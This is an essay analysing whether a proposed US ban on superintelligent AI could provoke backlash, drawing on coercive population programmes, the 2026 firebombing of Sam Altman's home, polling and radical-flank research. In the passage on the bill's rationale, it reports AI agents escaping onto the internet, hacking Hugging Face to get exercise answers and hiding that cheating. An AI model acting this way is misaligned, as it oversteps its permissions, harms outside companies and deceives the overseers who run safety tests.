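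Advocates could be right that superintelligence is coming, though, and still be wrong that it will kill people. Ehrlich correctly predicted that the world's population would keep growing, and it has more than doubled since he wrote, from 3.5 billion to over 8 billion. But he was wrong about what would follow, because farmers learned to grow far more food.

### When discrediting spread

In the population cases, coercion did the most damage to other efforts when many ordinary people had suffered it or thought they might be next. In India, for example, officials threatened far more people than they sterilized.

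The kind of harm probably mattered too. Sterilization affects the body and is hard to reverse, so the government's fall did not restore the fertility of men who had been forced into it. But milder penalties can also cause lasting anger. People in Bobai rioted over fines, and in Chinese cities where fines were high, parents came to trust their neighbours less.

Distrust spread most easily to services that shared a name or staff with the sterilization programs. In India, the nurse-midwives who recruited people for sterilization later offered vaccines, and in Peru, the clinics that sterilized women also delivered babies. But Peruvian mothers who had become wary of clinics mostly kept having their children vaccinated.

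For a backlash to happen, people also needed some way to withdraw their support or stop using public services. Indians could vote against Congress, and Peruvians could take a sick child to a private doctor, but Chinese villagers could only evade the rules.

Finally, family planning stayed discredited longest where opponents were ready to exploit the coercion. In India no major party had much to gain from attacking voluntary family planning after 1977, and the programme soon recovered. In Peru and Washington, politicians who already opposed contraception or abortion cited the coercion to justify restricting services or funds.

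These conditions come from three countries and one UN agency, and it is easy to find conditions that fit once the outcomes are known. They are a rough guide to where a backlash against AI safety might spread, but not to how likely it is.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The argument can be applied to the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, the most sweeping AI bill now before the US Congress. Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, and Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, announced the bill on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. Perrigo (2026), in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, reports that British lawmakers have a similar bill.

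*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the first summary from sponsors Sanders and Casar, defined superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. Many people would say that existing AI already meets this definition. The bill they introduced is narrower. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that it covers systems that outperform humans in most domains or tasks, and systems able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The bill would ban building or deploying either kind.

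The bill would also immediately pause work on "advanced" AI, which it defines as any system trained with at least 10^25 computing operations. The leading models probably passed that level in 2023. The pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written clear rules. After that, companies would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI.

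People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face the "corporate death penalty", meaning the government would dissolve them. The United States would also seek international agreements and use export controls to stop other countries from building superintelligence.

The sponsors argue that AI companies are already losing control of their systems. In July 2026, more than 1,000 of OpenAI's agents (AI programs that carry out tasks on their own) got onto the internet without permission and sent one another tens of thousands of messages. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover this, according to the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. The agents were taking part in a safety exercise. Axios' *Bernie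 Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that they hacked another company, Hugging Face, to find the answers to their assignment and then tried to hide their cheating. Anthropic and Meta have admitted that their systems also escaped control and broke into other companies' computers.

Some people who build AI agree with the sponsors. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) quotes Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking for himself, who thinks an existential catastrophe is the most likely outcome of the present course. A safety researcher at OpenAI also endorsed the bill. But the bill is unlikely to pass, since Republicans control Congress and President Trump has resisted calls for more oversight.

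The most detailed criticism so far is Del Schlangen's article of 19 November, Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). Schlangen points out that the bill bans superintelligence and also any system with one of six "precursor" traits, which it describes as ones that "could lead to" superintelligence. No person may develop, possess, fund or deploy such a system, and deployment includes use inside a company. The first trait is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. The sponsors said in their press release that today's models can automate research to build smarter AI and get round restrictions to hack into computers, which is another of the six traits. Schlangen concludes that the bill would outlaw the leading companies' present systems. He adds that prosecutors could charge people who broke the law recklessly as well as those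 who broke it on purpose.

Schlangen is probably right, given the wording he quotes. The sponsors' summary does have the new department supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, so the sponsors may expect companies to alter most of these systems instead of destroying them. But automating research draws on the same programming skills that make a model useful for other work, so it is hard to see how a company could remove the ability to automate research without losing much of that usefulness. The pause also makes less sense if the ban already covers most of the systems that would be waiting for a charter.

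The ban has also lost the sponsors at least one likely ally. Gary Marcus, a scientist who urged the Senate in 2023 to create an AI agency, opposed the bill on the day the sponsors announced it. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) accepts that a temporary pause may be necessary, perhaps for several years, but thinks a permanent ban by one country goes too far. He is only one person, but he still wants the agency, so his objection to the ban did not discredit the more modest proposal for him.

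Casar has since suggested a "skinny bill" that targets only recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs better AI. He hopes some Republicans might support it. Schlangen notes that the original bill mentions recursive self-improvement only once and never defines it, so the narrower version would need new drafting.

### A ban, limits on users, and violence

Overreach in the name of AI safety could include a law against advanced AI (such as the Sanders–Casar bill), limits on what ordinary people may run on their own computers, or violence by private individuals. The table compares these with the conditions from the population cases.

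| Condition | Ban on advanced AI | Limits on ordinary users | Private violence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Many ordinary people suffer | Only if they lose tools they already use | Yes | No |
| The harm is bodily and hard to reverse | No | No | Yes |
| Modest measures share its name or staff | Yes, in the Sanders–Casar bill | Probably | Name only |
| People can withdraw support | Yes, by voting | Yes, by voting or evading the rules | Yes, by shunning the movement |
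| Opponents are ready to exploit it | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A ban on systems that nobody has built yet would directly affect a few companies, their staff and their investors, and most voters wouldn't notice it. But if Schlangen is right about the precursor traits, the Sanders–Casar bill would also take away AI that a great many people use at work and at home. That would hurt far more people than India's sterilization drive did, though each of them much less, and the government could later restore access to the tools.

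Sanders and Casar's bill most resembles the population cases in its plan for a new department. The same officials would enforce the ban, supervise the destruction of forbidden systems, review new models and monitor existing ones for dangerous abilities. If people came to hate the ban, they would have good reason to distrust the reviewers too. Hawley's bill would put testing in the Department of Energy, which has many other responsibilities and would not have to jail people under the ban.

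A new government could also reverse an AI ban more fully than India's could reverse the sterilizations. AI companies could resume work the day after a repeal, so a ban that caused a strong backlash might delay them by only a few years and weaken every other safety measure.

Limits on ordinary users could spread resentment further, because enforcing them might involve searching people's homes and computers. Yudkowsky's proposal to track all GPUs would cover chips that people buy to play video games. The Sanders–Casar bill also seems to apply to users, because it bans possession. Someone who downloaded a model with one of the six traits could be breaking the law at home, and could be prosecuted if a prosecutor considered it reckless.

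Some advocates want to avoid this. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a treaty that would halt dangerous advances in AI while people kept access to current, safe applications. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded. But researchers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing power. A limit that only big data centres can exceed today might have to be lowered to cover small businesses in a few years, and perhaps eventually home computers.

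The brutality of local officials in India, China and Peru usually came from quotas, and the published summaries of the Sanders–Casar bill do not include one. An inspector who had to find a set number of illegal computers each month would be much more dangerous than one who only had to investigate complaints.

Private violence resembles the population cases least. It would have few victims and no government programme behind it. Moderates could truthfully say that they had nothing to do with it, which India's health ministry could not say about sterilization. But opponents could still associate the whole movement with an attacker who used its arguments, and an attacker can do harm without first passing a law or winning a majority. An attack in April 2026, described in the next section, showed that the risk is real.

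Opponents of AI regulation are already looking for proposals to exploit. Dossier's *'Safe and Effective'*, in a partisan newsletter, attacks an earlier Sanders proposal for federal approval of AI products as part of "the covid playbook" and a route to political censorship. Such licensing is much milder than a ban. The attack therefore also shows a limit to the backlash argument, because advocates who gave up their most extreme demands would still face opponents who describe moderate ones as censorship.

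### Replies to the argument

A government can take up a forecast and apply it in ways the forecaster cannot control, so AI risk advocates could repeat the pattern without running a state. Most of them can only write, lobby and protest, whereas Sanjay Gandhi could have officials arrested, but Ehrlich did not run a state either. Some advocates are also closer to power than Ehrlich was, since by Landau-Taylor's account members of the movement hold key positions in the American and British governments.

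People blamed the party, the police and the clinics for forced sterilization, while Ehrlich, who had warned about overpopulation, went on to win prizes. If AI followed the same course, AI risk advocates might keep their reputations while the officials who ran the testing programmes lost theirs.

Another reply is that most proposals would restrict companies rather than interfere with people's bodies. Ordering a company to stop training a model is very different from taking a man to a clinic in a police van, and few voters will feel sorry for the company. This is the strongest reason to doubt that a ban would cause anything like the anger of 1977, though it does not apply to the proposed prison sentences for individuals. Companies can also defend themselves much better than poor villagers could, by hiring lobbyists and lawyers. Resistance to an AI ban might therefore come mostly from a few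 powerful businesses, which would have reasons to oppose testing and reporting rules even if nobody had proposed a ban.

Advocates can also point to the difference between democratic law and emergency rule. Indians in 1976 could expect little help from courts or newspapers. But the US Congress would have to debate the Sanders–Casar bill in public, judges could strike down parts of it, and reporters could describe any abuses before they spread. Schlangen found problems in the bill two months after its introduction, when it had not yet harmed anyone.

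Ordinary lawmaking does not guarantee against abuse. American states passed their eugenic sterilization laws through elected legislatures, and the Supreme Court upheld Virginia's in 1927. In Peru, a law legalized sterilization, but the coercion came from officials' targets. An AI law could likewise be reasonable as written but become oppressive through the rules of the department enforcing it.

Even a ban that caused a severe backlash might be worth having if it prevented extinction. Someone confident of the forecast can accept this and still worry about backlash, because a permanent ban needs the support of successive governments. Winning a ban for four years would not be worthwhile if both the ban and the testing programmes were lost in the fifth.

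Asking for too little is also risky. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, wants governments to act now instead of waiting for another warning shot. If a model caused a disaster after regulators had tested and approved it, the public might decide that testing was useless. A frightened government might then rush through harsher laws with less debate than the Sanders–Casar bill has had.

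India's government likewise turned to targets in the 1960s, after its milder early programme failed to slow population growth. Voluntary measures on AI are already losing credibility in the same way. OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic each promised to pause development or delay new models if these became too dangerous for their safeguards. Sanders and Casar say none of the companies has taken meaningful steps to keep its promise, and cite this as a reason for the ban.

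## Evidence from AI politics so far

At about 4 a.m. on 10 April 2026, a man threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. It started a small fire on a metal gate and hurt nobody. The authorities say that less than an hour later, Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, hit the glass doors of OpenAI's headquarters with a chair and told guards he had come to burn the building down and kill anyone inside. *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (Lozano and Oyekanmi, 2026) reports that police found him with kerosene, a lighter and a document about "our impending extinction" that threatened Altman.

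The attack gave opponents of AI regulation a chance to discredit it, because the suspect had apparently acted on the same fear that motivates AI risk advocates. Some tried, but polls over the following months show no loss of support for regulation. The polls are much weaker evidence of how people would react to a harsh ban, since no government has enforced one.

### The suspect and PauseAI

PauseAI, founded in the Netherlands in 2023, campaigns for a halt to the development of the most powerful AI systems. Its *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) says that Moreno-Gama had joined the group's public forum on the chat platform Discord about two years earlier and posted 34 messages there. None explicitly called for violence, but moderators warned him about one they found ambiguous. PauseAI says he had no role in the organization, attended no events and took part in no campaigns.

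In one message from December 2025, he wrote, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." According to *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026), he also joined the forum of Stop AI, a separate group that protests at AI companies' offices, and asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned. Stop AI says he stopped posting after someone told him it would.

Garry Tan, who runs the startup investor Y Combinator, describes a much closer connection in *From AI Doomerism to Molotov Cocktail* (2026), calling Moreno-Gama a PauseAI member with six "community roles". On Discord, however, a role is a label attached to a user's account, and many forums let people pick their own, so he could have had six without doing anything for the organization. Tan also accuses PauseAI of deleting Moreno-Gama's messages. PauseAI replies that a moderator began deleting them, as is usual when banning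 someone, but stopped once the group realized that investigators might need them.

State prosecutors charged Moreno-Gama with attempted arson and two counts of attempted murder, according to OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026). He also faces federal charges, which at first included possessing an unregistered firearm and damaging property with explosives. Courthouse News Service's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO’s home* reports that federal prosecutors later brought new charges. He pleaded not guilty in the state case on 5 May, according to the Associated Press' *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home pleads not guilty*.

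His lawyer said in July that he had been suffering from acute psychosis at the time. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reports that his diagnosis could qualify him for diversion (treatment instead of prosecution), but that the defence was not seeking it for now. The judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August. If he was psychotic, his case is weak evidence of how most people respond to warnings of extinction, although the warnings may still have influenced him.

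### Who got the blame

Altman first suggested, without evidence, that a critical magazine investigation of him had led to the attack. He did so in a blog post published hours afterward, according to Mother Jones' *After the Attack on Sam Altman's Home* (2026). Others blamed the AI safety movement. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that "the doomers need to take a serious look at what they have helped incite", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash*.

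Tan made the longest version of this argument. He called the attack the predictable result of an ideology that rich donors had funded and newspapers had spread. He reasoned that if people hear that a company is about to kill everyone, one of them will conclude that killing its chief executive is self-defence. He also criticized politicians who cite the risk of extinction to justify what he called a "regulatory land grab", so he was using the attack to argue against regulation as well as violent language.

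Part of Tan's argument is hard to dismiss, because fear of extinction can seem to justify violence by individuals as well as coercion by governments. Agustín Covarrubias, who helps run Kairos, an organization that encourages people to work on AI risk, told The Washington Post that it would be wrong to blame the safety community. But he accepted that people can misread arguments about such high stakes as justifying extreme action, and said that preventing this takes constant effort.

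Tan's account does not explain why so few people who heard these warnings have attacked anyone. The warnings also came from the companies. In 2015 Altman called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", as quoted in Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts*. If such statements are incitement, the movement's critics would have to blame Altman too.

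OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, was more cautious than Tan. He said some of the conversation about AI was "not necessarily responsible" and had consequences. Angelo (2026), in *OpenAI policy chief says AI companies ‘need to do a much better*, presents this partly as criticism of the industry's own predictions of mass unemployment. Lehane complained about both "doomers" and people who promise a life of leisure. Jason Wolfe, who works on alignment at OpenAI, publicly objected to lumping all critics in as doomers. He softened his objection after reading Lehane's full remarks, according to Duffy in *The attack on Sam Altman exposed a dark underbelly*.

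The safety groups immediately condemned the attack on Sam Altman's home. In *FLI CEO's statement on the attack against Sam Altman's home* (2026), the head of the Future of Life Institute, PauseAI's largest single funder, called it "despicable and utterly indefensible." PauseAI argued that a peaceful movement makes violence less likely, because frightened people who have no lawful way to act may act alone. That is plausible, but any such group would want to believe it.

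In November 2025, OpenAI told staff to shelter in place after callers told police that Sam Kirchner, one of Stop AI's founders, was threatening to murder people at the company's offices. He had allegedly assaulted a colleague during an argument in which he reportedly suggested abandoning nonviolence. Stop AI says it removed him and his co-founder that year. Both had earlier belonged to PauseAI, and Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI's separate American organization, told Goldman that she had expelled them because they wanted to break the law. So the moderates had already split from the more radical activists before the attack, though their opponents did not always distinguish between the two groups.

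### Support for regulation held up

The best evidence on public opinion comes from two University of Pennsylvania surveys, one before the attack and one after. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports results from about 1,300 adults in each survey, 1,241 of whom took part in both.

| Opinion | Feb–March 2026 | June–July 2026 | Change in points (95% confidence interval) |
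| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | 65.4% | 67.9% | +2.5 (−2.1 to +7.2) |
| Government has done too much | 8.2% | 8.3% | +0.1 (−2.8 to +2.9) |
| AI's effect on the United States will be negative | 41.9% | 39.5% | −2.4 (−7.2 to +2.4) |
| Opposes new data centres in own area | 48.9% | 60.6% | +11.8 (+6.9 to +16.6) |

The small rise in support for regulation could easily be due to chance, but the interval makes a fall of more than about 2 points unlikely. Among people who answered both times, support rose by 3.4 points (interval −0.3 to +7.1), so even a fall of half a point looks unlikely. Among Republicans, whom critics of regulation might have found easiest to persuade, the share who wanted more regulation rose from 53 to 58 per cent.

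Support for regulation could still have grown more without the attack. It was already rising in the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), where the share of adults who thought the government was not doing enough to regulate AI went from 69 per cent in April 2025 to 74 per cent in March 2026. In the same week as the attack, Anthropic also announced Mythos, a model alarmingly good at finding security flaws, and this may have raised support further. The Indian studies could compare heavily and lightly affected districts, but news of the firebombing reached the whole United States at once, so there is no unaffected comparison group. The second survey would also have missed a dip that lasted only a few weeks.

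Other polls taken after the attack had similar results. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report that 64 per cent of adults thought AI was developing too fast and 8 per cent too slowly. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, writing for the organization that ran the same poll, reports that eight in ten wanted the government to prioritize keeping AI under human control. In June, likely voters preferred mandatory safety standards to no regulation by 78 per cent to 8, according to AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). In August, 59 per cent supported strict regulation and 25 per cent supported minimal regulation, according to Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026).

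Comparing different pollsters' results can suggest a backlash that has not happened. Columbia Gorge News (2026) reports a June survey of registered voters in which 45 per cent said there was too little regulation of AI. Quinnipiac's figure in March was 74 per cent. The two polls used different questions and samples, so the 29-point gap over ten weeks is weak evidence that opinion changed. Annenberg asked mostly the same people the same question each time and found no fall.

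There is less evidence on support for a pause. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* (2025) found that in the summer of 2025, 67 per cent of adults favoured temporarily halting work on AI that could outperform people at most tasks, and 16 per cent opposed it. No pollster seems to have repeated the question since the attack. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that by September Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. They may have felt the same before April, since Balara's *Voters say go slow on AI development* (2025) found that eight in ten voters favoured a careful approach.

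No poll appears to have measured trust in PauseAI or any other safety group both before and after the attack, so these groups may have lost supporters even though regulation did not. General unease about AI has hardly changed. Pew Research Center (2026) found 52 per cent of adults more concerned than excited about AI in June, compared with 50 per cent in 2025.

### Data centres and bills

Violence over data centres is a second test. A few days before the attack on Altman's home, someone fired 13 shots into the home of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis councillor who had backed a data centre in his district, and left a note reading "No data centers". Gibson's eight-year-old son was inside. Police had not announced a suspect or a motive when the Post reported the case. Princeton researchers counted at least six cases of threats or harassment against local officials over AI or data centres in a year.

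The cause that the gunman apparently supported then became much more popular. Opposition to local data centres rose by 12 points in four months, and by 15 points among Republicans. New York and Texas have paused permits for large data centres, according to Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply*. This doesn't show that the shooting helped the cause, since residents had their own complaints about electricity bills and noise. But if a violent supporter reliably discredited a cause, we would expect opposition to data centres to have grown more slowly.

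No legislator seems to have publicly dropped an AI safety bill because of either attack, and no bill obviously failed because of one. This is weak evidence that the attacks had no effect, because legislatures rarely vote twice on the same text and a sponsor who quietly gave up would leave little trace. The most sweeping proposal, the Sanders–Casar ban on superintelligence, came five months after the firebombing. Its sponsors lost Gary Marcus's support over it, but he still wanted a federal AI agency.

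### A lawsuit against slowing down

The Associated Press story *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) reports that chatbot subscribers sued the four companies on 18 September 2026. The subscribers alleged that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting slower AI development.

American antitrust law generally forbids rival companies to agree to limit what they produce, because customers then pay more or get less. It has no general exception for good motives. Saying in public that the industry should slow down is not an agreement, so the subscribers will have to prove that the companies made one. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had already asked the government for a narrow waiver that would let companies discuss safety. Altman had said safety work need not wait for a waiver.

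The suit is a backlash against restraint that nobody had compelled. AI risk advocates therefore can't avoid resistance just by asking companies to hold back voluntarily. A law would be safer for the companies on antitrust grounds, since a company that obeys a statute has not conspired with its competitors. Most of the antitrust experts who answered in the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators, which might reduce the legal risk without a new law.

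A lawsuit is weak evidence of public opinion, though, because a few subscribers and a law firm can bring one, and they may be hoping for damages or a settlement. Three weeks later, the Associated Press poll found that eight times as many Americans thought AI was developing too fast as too slowly.

### When extremists help moderates

Sociologists call the more extreme part of a movement its radical flank. Doug McAdam, who studies social movements at Stanford, told Duffy that such flanks are common and can make moderates more credible. He thought the AI movement was gaining leverage even as people condemned its fringe.

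In *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (2022), Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg ran two online experiments with 2,772 people in total, one about animal rights and the other about climate change. Participants read about a moderate group, always described the same way, and a second group in the same movement. The researchers varied whether the second group had radical aims and whether it used radical tactics, such as destroying property. When it used radical tactics, participants saw the moderates as less radical, identified with them more and supported them more.

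Radical aims did not have this effect. The Sanders–Casar bill makes an extreme demand by lawful means, so if the result carries over to AI, the bill will not make advocates of safety testing look more reasonable by comparison. The firebombing might. But the participants had a clear description of two separate groups and answered questions immediately afterwards, whereas people who followed the news in April 2026 encountered two organizations with similar names and prominent critics who treated the movement as a single group.

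A study of a real protest found a similar pattern. In November 2022 activists from Just Stop Oil climbed gantries over the M25, the motorway around London, and stopped traffic for several days. Markus Ostarek and colleagues surveyed the same 1,415 British adults before and after the protest for *Radical climate protests linked to increases in public support for moderate organizations* (2024). Support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group, rose from 50.3 to 52.9 per cent. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth.

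This was not an experiment, and an annual UN climate conference opened in the same week. People who followed the news closely might have heard more about the protest and also warmed to environmental groups because of the conference. The effect was also small. If the attack on Altman's home had raised support for regulation by the same amount, Annenberg's surveys could not have distinguished the rise from chance.

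Other studies have found that violence hurt movements. *Does Violent Protest Backfire?* (2018), an experiment with 800 people by Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, found that violence by anti-racist protesters reduced support for them and increased support for the white nationalists they opposed. Jordi Muñoz and Eva Anduiza studied a 2016 riot in Barcelona that began while a survey was under way. People interviewed afterwards were about 12 points less likely to support the protest movement they associated with the rioters. Omar Wasow's *Agenda Seeding* (2020) estimates that violent protests in American cities moved between 1.5 and 7.9 per cent of white voters towards the Republicans in 1968. But Herbert Haines found in 1984 that donations to moderate civil rights organizations grew in the 1960s as more militant groups became prominent.

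These findings are consistent because violence tends to damage the people who commit it and anyone the public cannot tell apart from them. Moderates gain when people see them as a separate group that offers a better way to reach a goal they already have some sympathy for. In the 1960s, donors who feared militants could give to moderates instead, while white voters frightened by riots could vote for candidates who promised order. AI safety groups have two advantages, since most Americans already want more regulation and the groups condemned the attack immediately. But a future attack by one of PauseAI's organizers would damage PauseAI.

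### Why state compulsion is different

Most people experience a protest or an attack as news, so they can condemn the extremists while supporting the moderates, as the contrast effect requires. A villager in Uttar Pradesh in 1976 had no separate moderate group to turn to, because the same health workers worked for both the sterilization drive and the clinic.

A compulsory policy also threatens far more people than the fire at Altman's gate did. Its victims know it from experience, so a statement from a moderate group would not change their minds.

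For these reasons, the calm polls of 2026 are poor evidence against the argument about overreach. They suggest that one failed attack by a disturbed young man does not discredit AI safety rules. The studies of radical flanks don't show much more than that, because none of them covers people who had lost wages, property or control over their own bodies to the cause. The pauses on data centre permits do involve the state, but they restrict developers, and most nearby residents seem to want them.

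### Telling backlash from ordinary opposition

AI companies opposed even fairly modest rules long before anyone attacked Altman's home. Platformer lists several examples. OpenAI lobbied against SB 1047, a California bill on safety standards that the governor vetoed in 2024, and pressed the European Union to weaken its AI Act. While California was considering SB 53, which requires companies to be more open about safety, OpenAI had a sheriff deliver a subpoena to the home of an advocate for the bill. OpenAI later backed an Illinois bill that would limit companies' liability for serious harm if they published safety reports and had not caused the harm recklessly or intentionally.

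Political funds followed the same pattern. Leading the Future, a fund whose backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million. Its first announced target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored a bill that would require large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Bores had not proposed to ban anything. The fund's campaign began before the firebombing, so it was not a reaction to it, though people might have described it as one if it had begun in May 2026.

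Companies already opposed these rules, so their opposition after an attack or a harsh bill is not evidence of backlash. Backlash would appear among people who had supported moderate measures and then changed their minds. If legislators who had voted for safety testing began voting against it after a ban took effect, and gave the ban as their reason, that would be much stronger evidence than another hostile advertisement. If a fund spends just as much attacking supporters of testing whether or not they also support a ban, it is probably defending its backers' business.

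A survey experiment would separate the two more clearly. Suppose researchers randomly split 4,000 people in half. One half reads a fair summary of the Sanders–Casar bill, including its prison sentences, and the other reads about something unrelated. Both then say whether the government should test powerful models before release. If 68 per cent of the first half agree, compared with 75 per cent of the second, reading about the ban reduced support for testing by 7 points. Company lobbying could not explain the gap, because both halves had equal exposure to it.

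Reading about a ban is still much milder than losing a tool or facing a search. The closest equivalent to the Indian evidence would come from a state that restricted what people could run on their own computers while its neighbours did not. If support for safety testing then fell there but not in the neighbouring states, and fell most among people who had lost access, national lobbying would be an unlikely cause.
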